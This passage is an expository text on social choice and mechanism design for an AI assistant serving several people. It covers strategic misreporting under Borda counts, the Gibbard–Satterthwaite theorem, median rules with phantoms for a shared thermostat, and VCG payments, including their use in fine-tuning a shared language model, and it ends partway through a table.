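These results don't carry over neatly to an assistant with several users. Bester and Strausz, in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, indicated that their version of the principle fails with several people. Only one person in their counterexample had private information, and Evans and Reiche, in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, found that the principle holds in that case if payments are agreed in advance. It still fails when more than one person has private information, as with housemates who each know only their own ideal temperature. Theorists studying an assistant without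 full commitment therefore can't limit their search to procedures in which people directly report their preferences.

### An example of manipulation

The thermostat's settings lie on a line, but an assistant must often choose between options with no natural order, such as three restaurants. One common method is the *Borda count*. With three options, each person's first choice gets 2 points, their second gets 1 and their last gets 0, and the option with the most points in total wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that some methods developers use to train AI systems on people's preferences implicitly apply this rule.

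Suppose two people rank the options A, B, C, a third ranks them B, A, C, and the rule breaks ties in favour of B. If everyone is honest, A gets 5 points, B gets 4 and C gets none, so A wins. If the third person pretends to prefer C to A and reports B, C, A, then A and B both get 4 points, and the third person's favourite, B, wins on the tie-break.

If everyone does this, they can end up with an option that nobody wants. Suppose two people rank the options A, B, C and two others rank them B, A, C. If each person moves the other pair's favourite to the bottom, A, B and C all get 4 points. C ties for first even though everyone honestly ranks it last.

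### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No change to the points or the tie-break would solve this. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every reasonable rule of this kind has the same weakness. Suppose a rule meets these conditions:

- It asks each person for a ranking and selects a single option, with no payments and no element of chance.
- It can select at least three different options, depending on the rankings.
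- It accepts every possible strict ranking from every person.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is dictatorial, meaning one fixed person always gets their favourite among the options the rule can select. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator.

Asking for something other than rankings doesn't help. Gibbard proved a more general theorem that also covers systems where people grade the options, as Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes. By the revelation principle, if everyone always had a best way to fill in their grades, whatever the others did, a planner could ask for rankings and fill in the grades for them. The result would be a strategyproof rule based on rankings, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it would need a dictator.

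One proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rests on two properties of every strategyproof rule.

**The winner keeps winning if nothing new moves above it.** Suppose A wins, and then one person changes their ranking without moving any option from below A to above it. If this made B win, someone would have a reason to lie. If the old ranking put B above A, a person who held it would gain by reporting the new one. If the old ranking put A above B, the new one does too, so a person who held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. It follows that if someone swaps two neighbouring options, the winner either stays the same or becomes the option that moved up.

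**An option can't win if everyone ranks some other attainable option above it.** Suppose option C is attainable, meaning some set of rankings makes it win. If everyone then moves C to the top, C still wins however they arrange the other options, so C wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Now suppose another option, B, won even though everyone ranked C above it. Moving C to the top of every ranking would put nothing new above B, so B would still win, which is a contradiction.

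Now suppose everyone ranks the options A, C, B, so that A wins. One person at a time, the rankings change to A, B, C and then to B, A, C. By the end, everyone ranks B first, so B wins. The winner must therefore change from A to B when one particular person, the pivot, moves B above A. The table shows the situation just before and after the pivot's move, then further changes to the rankings.

| Step | People who changed before the pivot | The pivot | People who had not yet changed | Winner |
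|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

B still wins at step 3 because nothing new has moved above it. At step 4 the pivot moves A back above B, so the winner must be A or B. If B won, it would also win at step 1, since returning to those rankings puts nothing new above B. But A wins at step 1, so A wins at step 4. A still wins at step 5 because nothing new has moved above it. At step 6 some people move B above A, so the winner must again be A or B. B can't win because everyone ranks C above it, so A wins.

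At step 6, A wins even though the pivot is the only person who doesn't rank it last. No matter how the others change their rankings, they can't move any new option above A, so A wins whenever the pivot ranks it first. By the same argument, someone can force B to win and someone can force C to win. These must all be the same person, since otherwise two people could force different winners at once. With more than three options, the proof is longer but uses the same kind of argument.

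### Letting chance decide

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn people's rankings into a probability for each option instead of a single winner. A ranking doesn't show how much someone prefers one option to another, so he called such a rule strategyproof only if ranking the options honestly maximises a person's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their true ranking.

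Three of Gibbard's examples are strategyproof rules that use chance. The organisers can draw one ballot from a hat and choose its top option, draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, or toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules in which only one person's ranking can matter and rules in which only two options can ever win. The original theorem follows almost immediately. If a rule leaves nothing to chance, all the rules in its lottery must always choose the same option, so the rule must be of one of these two kinds.

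A vote between two options drawn at random can select one that everyone ranks below a third option. Gibbard showed that if there are at least three options and the rule must never do this, only *random dictatorship* remains. It draws one person with fixed probabilities and selects that person's favourite.

Random dictatorship has some appeal because people have no reason to lie and don't need to know anything about one another. Also, if everyone is equally likely to be drawn, an option that 30 per cent of people like best has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so a majority can't shut out a minority altogether.

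However, random dictatorship ignores everything except people's favourites, so it misses opportunities for compromise. Suppose one person values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, while another values A at 0, B at 0.8 and C at 1. Random dictatorship with equal chances selects A or C, which gives each person 0.5 on average, so both would rather have B for certain. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, only outright dictatorships are strategyproof and never leave people with a lottery they would all swap for another.

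Random dictatorship also causes a large welfare loss in the thermostat case. If the ideals are 18, 21 and 27 °C, drawing one person at random and setting their ideal gives an average total loss of 84, compared with a lowest possible total of 42. With squared losses and equal chances, the average is always twice the lowest possible total. For three people with evenly spread ideals, random dictatorship has an expected welfare loss of 22.2 per person, while an assistant that ignored everyone and set 20 °C would have an expected loss of 11.1.

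### Ways around the theorem

Each condition of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem suggests a possible way to avoid its limit. One is to use the assistant only where people's preferences follow a certain pattern. For example, if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal on either side, choosing the median ideal is strategyproof. But a designer can't make people's preferences fit this pattern, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting rankings that don't fit forces some people to misreport.

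Another is to charge people for their influence on the decision, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules do. Payments get around the theorem because everyone can be assumed to prefer paying less for the same decision, which rules out many preferences. This works less well if people care about what happens to one another, as people who share a home or work in a team often do. Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, give the example of an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who expects to lose to a friend can bid zero, which saves the friend money without changing the bidder's own result. They prove that if people have even slight unreported concerns of this kind, the only fully safe rules for a shared decision are dictatorial or choose between just two outcomes, even with payments.

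A designer could also settle for a Bayesian incentive-compatible rule. This leaves many more rules to choose from, including rules that reproduce the outcomes of any talk equilibrium, but whether honesty is a person's best strategy then depends on their beliefs about the others.

An assistant might instead offer a shortlist and leave the final choice open. Conitzer and Walsh report that some rules for choosing a set of options are strategyproof under certain assumptions about how people compare sets. But the group will usually need a single option. If a fixed procedure picks it from the shortlist, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem again applies to the whole process, and if a random draw picks it, Gibbard's later result applies.

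Some people dislike lying. If they prefer to be honest whenever a lie wouldn't change the result, many implausible equilibria disappear, such as everyone voting for an option they dislike because no single vote could change the result. In work that Conitzer and Walsh describe, this small preference for honesty greatly reduced the number of equilibria when each person voted for one option. But it doesn't stop the third person in the Borda example from lying, because that lie changes the result.

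Finally, a useful lie might be too hard to find. Under a Borda count, one person who knows the other votes can find one easily by ranking the option they want to win first, then filling each remaining place with any option that can go there without beating it. When two people coordinate their lies, the problem is NP-hard. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, it is NP-hard even for one person.

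NP-hardness is weak protection against lying because it concerns the worst cases as the number of options grows. With three options, one person has only six rankings to try. Conitzer and Walsh cite experiments in which an algorithm often found successful lies quickly under the single transferable vote, even with hundreds of options. They also describe a simple method for manipulating the Borda count that never needs more than one liar beyond the minimum.

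On the other hand, if people struggle to find their best lie, insisting on an incentive-compatible rule can be a mistake. The revelation principle assumes that people can work out their best strategies without effort. Conitzer and Walsh mention cases in which a manipulable rule does at least as well as any incentive-compatible rule, and strictly better when people can't compute their best lies.

### Does manipulability matter in practice?

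The theorem shows only that some combination of preferences gives somebody a reason to lie. That combination may be rare, people may not recognise it, and the lie may do little harm. For example, supporters of a weak third candidate often vote for one of the two leaders. Their votes may elect whoever would have won an honest run-off between those two.

For a very large class of voting rules, and under some assumptions about how votes vary, whether a group of liars can change the result depends on the group's size. A group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never can, and one much larger than that almost always can. In a population of a million, the dividing line is on the order of a thousand people acting together. This is reassuring for an assistant that serves a large population and faces only scattered liars, but not for one that serves a household of three,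 where one person can often change the result.

Conitzer and Walsh also report Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz's stronger version of the theorem. If a rule with at least three options differs substantially from every rule that people can't manipulate, then some minimum share of all possible combinations of rankings must give someone a reason to lie. That minimum shrinks as the numbers of people and options grow, but only polynomially rather than exponentially. The result treats every combination of rankings as equally likely, but real preferences are usually more structured.

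Manipulation can also do harm when it is common but the winners seem good. Voters may abandon a third candidate whom most of them like because each expects the others to do so. People who know how the others will vote gain more influence than those who don't, and everyone may spend effort on tactics that cancel out. The votes also become a poor record of what people wanted. This is serious for an assistant that learns from past reports, because it may never find out how popular the abandoned option was.

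## Theory for preferences on a line: the median and its relatives

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people might hold any ranking of the options. When the options are temperatures, most rankings are implausible. Someone whose ideal is 21 °C will usually prefer 23 to 26, and 19 to 15. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie on a line, each person has one ideal point, and they prefer the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. The definition doesn't restrict how people compare options on opposite sides. Someone who likes 21 but can't stand the cold may prefer 25 to 20.

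The economist Duncan Black studied such preferences in 1948. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) credits him with showing that, for an odd number of people, the median ideal beats any other option in a majority vote, and that choosing it is strategyproof. The median wins because the person with that ideal and everyone on the cooler side will vote against anything warmer, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies in the other direction. If the ideals are 18, 21 and 27, then 21 beats 22 by two votes to one, even though 22 has the lower total squared loss.

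### Checking each possible lie

Take one person and hold the other reports fixed. Let m be the median when this person is honest.

- If their ideal is m, they already have their favourite.
- If their ideal is below m, any other report up to m leaves the median where it is. A report above m either leaves it there or raises it, which takes it further from their ideal.
- If their ideal is above m, the same argument applies in reverse.

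So no lie helps, whatever the others report and however fast discomfort grows with distance. The argument also applies to each person separately, so if one housemate's preferences aren't single-peaked, that housemate may have a reason to lie, but the others still don't.

Groups can't gain by lying together either, unless they compensate one another. Raising the median above 21 requires someone whose ideal is 21 or lower to claim more than 21, which leaves that person worse off. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that groups can't gain this way under any strategyproof rule on single-peaked preferences.

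With an even number of people, there may be two middle reports. Weymark notes that Black let one person break the tie. A couple setting a thermostat could instead count 20 degrees as a third report and take the median. If they prefer 24 and 28, the thermostat is set to 24, and if they prefer 17 and 24, it is set to 20.

### Moulin's phantoms

In 1980 Hervé Moulin showed that adding fixed votes in this way gives every strategyproof rule that depends only on people's ideal points and treats everyone alike. In Weymark's statement of the theorem, these are exactly the rules that choose the median of n people's reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, which economists call *phantoms*. If the rule must also never choose an option when everyone prefers another, n − 1 phantoms are enough.

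For three people and a thermostat that runs from 10 to 30 °C, the choice of four phantoms can give very different rules:

| Phantoms | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 30, 30 | Chooses the middle report |
| 10, 10, 10, 30 | Chooses the lowest report |
| 18, 18, 24, 24 | Chooses the middle report, but never goes below 18 or above 24 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | Always chooses 20 |
| 10, 16.67, 23.33, 30 | Chooses the median of the three reports, 16.67 and 23.33 |

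A landlord who wants to protect the pipes and limit the heating bill could therefore set a minimum and a maximum temperature without giving anyone a reason to lie.

To see why there are no other rules of this kind, suppose the outcome is warmer than one person's ideal. No false report by that person can lower it. If one did, someone with the same ideal who minds heat much more than cold would gain by making it. Falsely reporting 10 can't raise the outcome either, because then someone whose ideal really was 10 would gain by reporting this person's ideal instead. So the outcome stays the same if this person reports 10. Likewise, anyone whose ideal is warmer than the outcome could report 30 without changing it.

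*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea. The temperatures a strategyproof rule picks when each person reports one of the two extremes determine what it picks in every other case. If the rule treats everyone alike, its choice in those extreme cases depends only on how many people report 30. With three people that number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the four resulting temperatures are the phantoms.

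The argument relies on the possibility that someone minds heat much more than cold, or the reverse. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that further rules are strategyproof if the designer knows that everyone's discomfort depends only on the distance from their ideal temperature, as with squared losses. For example, an assistant serving one person could set the temperature to 15 or 25, whichever is nearer to the person's report. Someone who likes 19 and dislikes heat and cold equally would report honestly and get 15, but someone who likes 19 and can't stand the cold would claim 21 to get 25.

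### Where a gamed average ends up

Phantoms also explain the outcome when the assistant commits to the average and everyone reports strategically. In equilibrium, anyone who wants it warmer than the outcome reports 30, and anyone who wants it cooler reports 10. If one of three people reports 30 and the others report 10, the average is 16.67. If two report 30, it is 23.33. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that the equilibrium outcome is unique and equals the median of the true ideals and these averages.

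For ideals of 18, 21 and 27, the five numbers in order are 16.67, 18, 21, 23.33 and 27, so the outcome is 21, the average of the equilibrium reports 10, 23 and 30. For ideals of 18, 24 and 27, the median is the phantom at 23.33, which is nobody's ideal, and all three people report an extreme.

Renault and Trannoy were interested in minorities. Suppose two people like 10 and one likes 30. The plain median is 10, the same as it would be without the third person, and the total squared loss is 400. The gamed average is 16.67, with a total squared loss of 267, the lowest possible. Renault and Trannoy point to tax systems that work this way, such as those of Spain and Italy, where taxpayers may direct a small share of their income tax to a church. The overall split is an average of individual choices, weighted by how much tax each person pays.

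Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, extended the result to a wide range of rules that includes the average. They also showed that if people keep adjusting their reports in response to one another's, the reports reach an equilibrium under generalised versions of the average too.

The gamed average is in one respect more reliable than asking people for their ideals and taking the median. Nunez and Xefteris observe in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that the median rule has equilibria in which everyone reports the same number, even one they all dislike. The average has no such equilibria. But honesty is always a best strategy under the median, so people would reach a bad equilibrium only by ignoring a safe and simple option.

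The average has a larger weakness when people don't know each other's ideals, as Renault and Trannoy assume they do. Suppose three people each report once, knowing only their own ideal and that ideals are spread evenly from 10 to 30 degrees. Someone who likes 22 expects the other two reports to average 20 and so claims 26, while anyone whose ideal is above 23.33 claims 30. The gap between claim and ideal grows to 6.67 degrees for someone who likes 23.33, then shrinks to zero at 30. The average squared gap is 14.8. Averaging three independent reports divides this by three, so the expected welfare loss is 4.94 per person.

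### Welfare compared with talk

The plain median does slightly better than that. Three ideals divide the 20-degree scale into four gaps, and the median differs from the average by a third of the difference between the two middle gaps. With ideals of 18, 21 and 27, those gaps are 3 and 6, so the median is one degree below the average. When ideals are drawn independently and uniformly from the scale, the average square of a gap is 40 and the average product of two gaps is 20. The expected squared difference between the middle gaps is 40 + 40 − 2 × 20 = 40. Dividing by 9 gives 4.44 as the expected squared difference between the median and the average.

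Adding phantoms at 16.67 and 23.33 nearly halves the expected loss, to 400/162, or 2.47. The phantom at 16.67 decides the outcome when one ideal lies above it and two lie below. In those cases, the ideal above is 23.33 on average and the two below are 13.33, so the three together average 16.67. Each phantom is therefore at the best estimate of the average ideal in the cases it decides. Jennings and colleagues proved that, with evenly spread ideals and squared losses, no other rule in Moulin's class that can reach every temperature does as well on average. They also found that no such rule has a smaller worst-case total loss.

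| Arrangement | Expected welfare loss per person (squared degrees) | What people must know or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, finest equilibrium | 2.02 | How ideals are spread, and how the assistant and the others will behave |
| Median with phantoms at 16.67 and 23.33 | 2.47 | Nothing about the others |
| Average, ideals known to everyone | 2.47 | The others' ideals |
| Talk, two messages | 2.78 | How ideals are spread, and how the assistant and the others will behave |
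| Plain median | 4.44 | Nothing about the others |
| Average, ideals private | 4.94 | How ideals are spread, and how the others will behave |

So a strategyproof rule doesn't always produce higher welfare than talk, but it does remove the dependence on beliefs. The talk equilibria can break down if a housemate reads the other reports first, but this makes no difference under either median rule.

Talk's advantage over the best median rule also shrinks as the group grows. For 101 people, the loss per person is 0.32 under the plain median, 0.08 in the finest talk equilibrium, and about 0.08 under the median with evenly spaced phantoms.

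To place the phantoms well, the designer still needs to know roughly how people's ideals are spread. If the three people prefer 26, 27 and 28, the plain median gives the best outcome, 27, while the phantoms pull the temperature down to 26. Badly placed phantoms reduce welfare but don't affect honesty, provided the assistant fixes their positions before it receives the reports.

The comparison depends even more on the assumption of squared losses. Suppose instead that discomfort grows in proportion to distance, so that four degrees off is only twice as bad as two. With an odd number of people, the median then minimises the total loss. For 18, 21 and 27, the total distance is 9 at the median, 21, and 10 at the average, 22. The best rule for welfare is now strategyproof, and the assistant doesn't need to commit to it. An assistant that trusts the reports and wants to maximise welfare will choose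 the median, and people who expect this have no reason to lie. Commitment matters in the thermostat example because, with squared losses, such an assistant would want to move from the median towards the average.

### More than one issue

If the assistant sets humidity as well as temperature, it can take the median report for each. Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti extended the theory to several dimensions in 1993. Using their model, Jennings and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule must consist of a separate strategyproof rule for each issue.

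The result requires a stronger version of single-peakedness: if option A lies between a person's ideal and option B on every issue, the person must like A at least as much as B. Taking the median separately on each issue is then strategyproof. A lie about temperature or humidity can only leave the outcome on that issue unchanged or move it further from the liar's ideal. The honest outcome therefore lies between the liar's ideal and the outcome of the lie on both issues.

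The condition fails when issues interact. Suppose someone likes 22 °C at 40 per cent humidity, and every ten extra points of humidity feel to them like one more degree of warmth. Their two housemates both want 60 per cent humidity, but one wants 19 °C and the other 25 °C. If everyone is honest, the medians are 22 °C and 60 per cent, which feels two degrees too warm to this person. By claiming to like 20 °C, they lower the median temperature to 20 °C and are more comfortable.

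No rule solves this in general. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if people can have any continuous and convex preferences, and the possible outcomes vary in two or more dimensions, every strategyproof rule has a dictator. Convex means roughly that a mixture of two options is never worse than both of them.

An assistant can avoid the theorem by limiting the household to a single scale of presets, running in a straight line from "cool and dry" to "warm and humid". Preferences that are strictly convex over all combinations of temperature and humidity are single-peaked along such a line, so choosing the median of the members' preferred presets is strategyproof. However, the combination that would suit people best may not be on the scale.

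Taking a separate median for each issue can give a bad result even when the issues don't interact. Suppose three housemates have €60 a week to spend on meals out, films and day trips, and each wants to spend it all on a different item. The median for every item is zero, so they spend nothing. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their preferred budget, everyone has a loss of 3,600, whereas spending €20 on each item would reduce it to 2,400. On a single line, no alternative can be better for everyone than the median, because any move away from it makes somebody worse off.

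Now suppose each housemate wants to divide the money equally between two of the three items, and each would leave out a different one. The median for every item is then €30, which adds up to €90, more than the €60 available. Novikov notes that medians taken separately may break a shared budget. Separate medians avoid this problem if the assistant can combine any level of one issue with any level of the others. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) make an assumption of this kind so that they can use a median in training a model on several people's feedback.

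Some budget problems still have strategyproof rules. If a fixed total is split between two items, the group only has to choose one item's share, so the rules for a single issue apply. For more items, Jennings and colleagues describe rules that are strategyproof if each person's loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and ideal amounts. One family of these rules moves the phantoms until the medians add up to the budget.

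### Which of an assistant's choices lie on a line

The median and related rules are best suited to single quantities that people can find too large or too small, such as the volume of music, the length of a summary, the price of a shared present or how cautiously to invest joint savings. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) gives the example of where to build a school or hospital, which people usually want nearby.

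An ordered scale isn't enough, though. Start times for a meeting run from early to late, but someone with a lunch appointment may like both 10 am and 3 pm and be unable to attend at noon. A noisy office printer can go anywhere along a corridor, but some people will want it close and others as far away as possible. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) studies groups that mix these two kinds of preferences. Restaurants have no natural order, and sorting them by price helps only if price is nearly all that people care about.

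The median rule could fail for the thermostat too. Suppose one person likes 24 best but would rather have 18 with a thick duvet than 21, and the other two like 18 and 21 best. If all three report their ideals, the median is 21. If the first person reports 17 instead, the median is 18, which they prefer to 21.

An assistant that asks only for ideal points can't detect that someone has two peaks, because that person submits one number like everyone else. A designer can check by asking people to rank several settings. If someone ranks the middle of any three settings last among them, their preferences aren't single-peaked in that order. To test whether issues interact, the designer can ask people for their ideal temperature at 40 per cent humidity and again at 60 per cent. If a person's two answers differ, taking separate medians for temperature and humidity may reward lying.

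These questions should come from a trial in which people's answers can't affect their own thermostat. Otherwise, they may answer strategically to influence which rule the designer adopts.

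## Theory with payments: charging people for their influence

The median rule works only when the options lie on a line, and it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Payments remove both limitations. If people have to pay for changing the group's decision, an assistant can ask how much they want something without giving them a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara ask an assistant to book a holiday cottage, and the choice is between X and Y. Having X rather than Y is worth €30 to Ann. Having Y rather than X is worth €20 to Ben and €25 to Cara. The assistant asks for these amounts and books the cottage with the higher total, which is Y, by 45 to 30. It then charges each person for the loss that their report causes the other two:

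- Ann and Cara get €25 of value from Y. Without Ben's report, X would have won by 30 to 25 and they would have got €30. Ben pays the difference, €5.
- Ann and Ben get €20 from Y. Without Cara's report, X would have won by 30 to 20 and they would have got €30. Cara pays €10.
- Without Ann's report, Y would still have won, so Ann pays nothing.

Economists call this a *pivot payment*, because only people whose reports change the decision pay. It is the best-known payment in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) family, which William Vickrey (1961), Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) developed. Vickrey contributed the auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. That price is also a pivot payment, because the runner-up would have won the object if the winner had not bid.

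### Why honesty is always best

Ben can't lower his bill for Y by claiming less. Any claim above €5 makes Y win and costs him €5. If he claims less than €5, X wins and he misses out on a net gain of €15. Ann could get X by claiming more than €45, but she would then pay €45 for something worth €30 to her.

The general proof is short. Let v(x) be what option x is really worth to one person, and let R(x) be the total value that the others report for it. Let M be the highest R(x) of any option, which is the most the others could have had without this person. If the assistant chooses x, the person pays M − R(x), so their net gain is

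v(x) − [M − R(x)] = v(x) + R(x) − M

This person's report can't change M, so they want the option with the highest v(x) + R(x). The assistant chooses the option with the highest *reported* value plus R(x), so an honest report makes it choose the option they want. This holds whatever the others report, so the rule is strategyproof.

The proof assumes that a person's utility is the value of the option to them minus their payment, which economists call quasilinear utility. This means that a euro matters equally to them whichever option wins and however much they have already paid, and that they can afford the bill. *Inference Auctions* (2026), which uses VCG payments to charge users who compete for a language model's computing time, states its guarantee for users with quasilinear utility.

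Under VCG, the assistant may be tempted to change the payments, so its commitment has to cover them. The median rule needed a commitment to stop the assistant from changing the decision, but under VCG honest reports already lead to the option with the highest total value, so it has no reason to choose another. If the money leaves the group, the assistant could do more good by waiving Cara's €10, but if she expects that, she can report any value without having to pay. If the assistant's owner keeps the money, the assistant is tempted to charge Cara more, because it knows she would have paid up to €25. Field records covered later show that some auction operators have departed from their own rules.

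### Where the money goes

Ann, Ben and Cara get €45 of value from cottage Y and pay €15 in total. If the money leaves the group, they keep €30, no more than they would have had from cottage X without any payments. Giving the money back would be better, but splitting it equally would ruin the incentives, because each person could raise their own refund by reporting in a way that made the others pay more.

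A refund is safe only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. One natural refund is a third of what the assistant would have collected if that person had not taken part. Without Ben, Cara would have lost to Ann, who would have paid €25, so Ben gets €8.33. The same calculation gives Cara €6.67 and Ann nothing. The refunds total €15.

This is luck. If Y were worth €100 to Ben and €100 to Cara, removing either of them would not change the decision, so nobody would pay anything. But if either were absent, the other would pay €30. Each would therefore be due a refund of €10, and no money would have been collected to pay it.

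Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no scheme of refunds can make payments always add up to zero if the rule is strategyproof, always chooses the option with the highest total value, and must work for any values people might have. Under any such rule, each person's net gain is the total value minus an amount that doesn't depend on their own report. If the payments cancel out, the net gains of all n people add up to the total value. So n − 1 times the total value must equal a sum of n amounts, each independent of a different person's report. For most decisions, the highest total value can't be split up in this way.

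The thermostat with three people is an exception. Suppose each person's monthly loss, measured in euros, is the squared difference in degrees between the setting and their ideal. The assistant sets 22 °C, the best compromise for ideals of 18, 21 and 27, and charges pivot payments. It then gives each person a sixth of the squared difference between the other two people's reported ideals.

| € a month | Person who likes 18 | Person who likes 21 | Person who likes 27 | Total |
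|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at 22 °C | 16 | 1 | 25 | 42 |
| Pivot payment | 8 | 0.50 | 12.50 | 21 |
| Refund | 6 | 13.50 | 1.50 | 21 |
| Payment after refund | 2 | −13 | 11 | 0 |

If the person who likes 27 claims 30, the temperature rises to 23 and their discomfort falls by €9. But their pivot payment rises by €12, so the lie costs them €3, which equals the welfare loss it causes. The refunds always add up to the payments because the payments depend on the squared differences between pairs of ideals, and the money from each pair can go to the third person, whose own claim doesn't affect the amount.

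With these refunds, the group gets the best possible temperature and loses no money, and nobody needs to know anything about the others. No arrangement without payments achieved all of this. But the assistant must know in advance that everyone's discomfort is the squared distance between the actual temperature and their preferred one, and that everyone would pay the same amount to avoid each unit of discomfort.

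The refunds matter a great deal. If people's ideal temperatures are evenly spread from 10 to 30 °C and the money leaves the group, pivot payments cost an average of €11.10 per person. That is as bad as setting 20 °C without asking anyone, and well over twice the average welfare loss of the plain median.

### Charging for expected harm

With only two people, no safe refund balances the payments, because there is no third person to receive the money. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, published a way to balance the budget by giving up some of the protection against lying. Each person pays for the harm their report would do on average, given what the others might want. This charge depends only on the person's own report, so the assistant can give the money to the others without affecting anyone's incentives.

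Suppose a couple's ideals are evenly spread, and each partner pays the other a quarter of the squared distance between their own report and 20. If the first prefers 24 and the second prefers 18, the assistant sets 21, and the first pays €4 and receives €1.

Suppose someone's ideal is t degrees from 20, and they expect their partner's ideal to be 20 on average. If they report r degrees from 20, they lose (r/2 − t)² in discomfort and r²/4 in payment, apart from terms they can't affect. The sum is smallest at r = t, so on average they do best by reporting honestly.

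Honesty may no longer be the best choice when people know more about each other's preferences. If the person who likes 24 knows that their partner likes 18 and will say so, an honest report costs them €9 in discomfort and €4 in payment. Claiming 25 costs them €6.25 in discomfort and €6.25 in payment, which saves 50 cents. This rule, known as the expected-externality rule, is therefore Bayesian incentive-compatible and shares the weakness of such rules, which is that honesty may not be best if people's beliefs about each other differ from those the rule assumes.

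### Collusion

A group can easily manipulate pivot payments, whereas it can manipulate the median only if its members compensate one another. Suppose Y is worth only €5 each to Ben and Cara, while X is still worth €30 to Ann, so the assistant should book X. If Ben and Cara both claim €100, Y wins by €200 to €30. Neither of them pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have beaten Ann's. Total welfare falls from €30 to €10.

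Neither could do this without the other. If Ben alone claimed €100, he would pay €25 for something worth €5 to him. But once they agree to lie, neither has a reason to back out, because reporting honestly wouldn't improve their own result while the other keeps lying.

One person with two accounts can collude alone, which matters for an assistant that serves strangers online. Collusion can also arise without an agreement. Paes Leme and colleagues describe a broker who bids for two clients and, when two bids are equally good for one client, picks the one that helps the other. An AI company whose software bids for many users could be in the same position. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that if honesty must be each person's best strategy and taking part must never leave anyone worse off, the only rules for a single object that are safe from this kind of collusion offer it to people in turn at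 fixed prices. Such rules don't always give the object to the person who values it most.

### Whose euros count, and which other rules are possible

VCG measures welfare by what people would pay. If Cara loses her job and can now offer at most €8 for cottage Y, X wins by €30 to €28, although she likes Y as much as before. The rule is strategyproof in both cases, but it gives more influence to people who can spare more money.

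The assistant can correct for this by counting some people's euros more than others'. If it counts Cara's double, her offer of €8 adds 16 to Y's total and Y wins by 36 to 30. She then pays €5, half the €10 loss she causes the others. But the assistant must not base the weights on what people report about their own wealth, or they will gain by understating it.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that strategyproof rules with payments must take one form if they can choose any of at least three options and people may value those options in any way. The rule must give each person a fixed weight and each option a fixed bonus, then choose the option with the highest weighted total of people's values plus its bonus. A dictatorship is the extreme case in which one person has all the weight.

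This excludes the "least misery" rule, which ranks options only by their value to the worst-off person. Suppose Ben values X at 3 and Y at 6. If Ann values X at 2 and Y at 1, the lowest value is 2 under X and 1 under Y, so the rule picks X. If she instead values X at 10 and Y at 5, the lowest values are 3 and 5, so it picks Y.

Ann will report honestly in the first case only if X costs her at most €1 more than Y, and in the second only if X costs her at least €5 more. Her payment for each option can't depend on her own report, because she would then choose the report that made the same option cheapest, so no prices can meet both conditions. Designers who want an assistant to protect the worst-off person therefore can't make that rule strategyproof by adding charges, unless they know that people's values follow some helpful pattern.

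### Charging groups that share a fine-tuned model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups that share one language model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group submits its size and a *reward model*, a program that scores possible responses by how much the group likes them. The provider then trains the shared model further, or *fine-tunes* it, to raise the members' total expected score, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from the original model. This penalty corresponds to the fixed bonus in Roberts's theorem.

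Without payments, groups have a reason to lie under almost any conditions. For example, a group whose scores are all positive but not all equal always gains by understating the score of its least favourite response. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group the loss it causes the others, with the penalty included in the calculation. They prove that a group then always does best by reporting both its size and its scores honestly, and that an honest group never loses by taking part. If processing errors distort every score by at most ε, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores.

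Their experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. To save computing time, they trained a separate model for each reward, blended these into a limited set of candidates and searched only that set. In one test, a group of 4 wanted the model to be helpful, a group of 5 wanted it to be harmless and a group of 3 wanted it to be funny. The table shows what happened when the first group overstated its size.

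| Size the first group reported | Value it got from the model | Value minus payment | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
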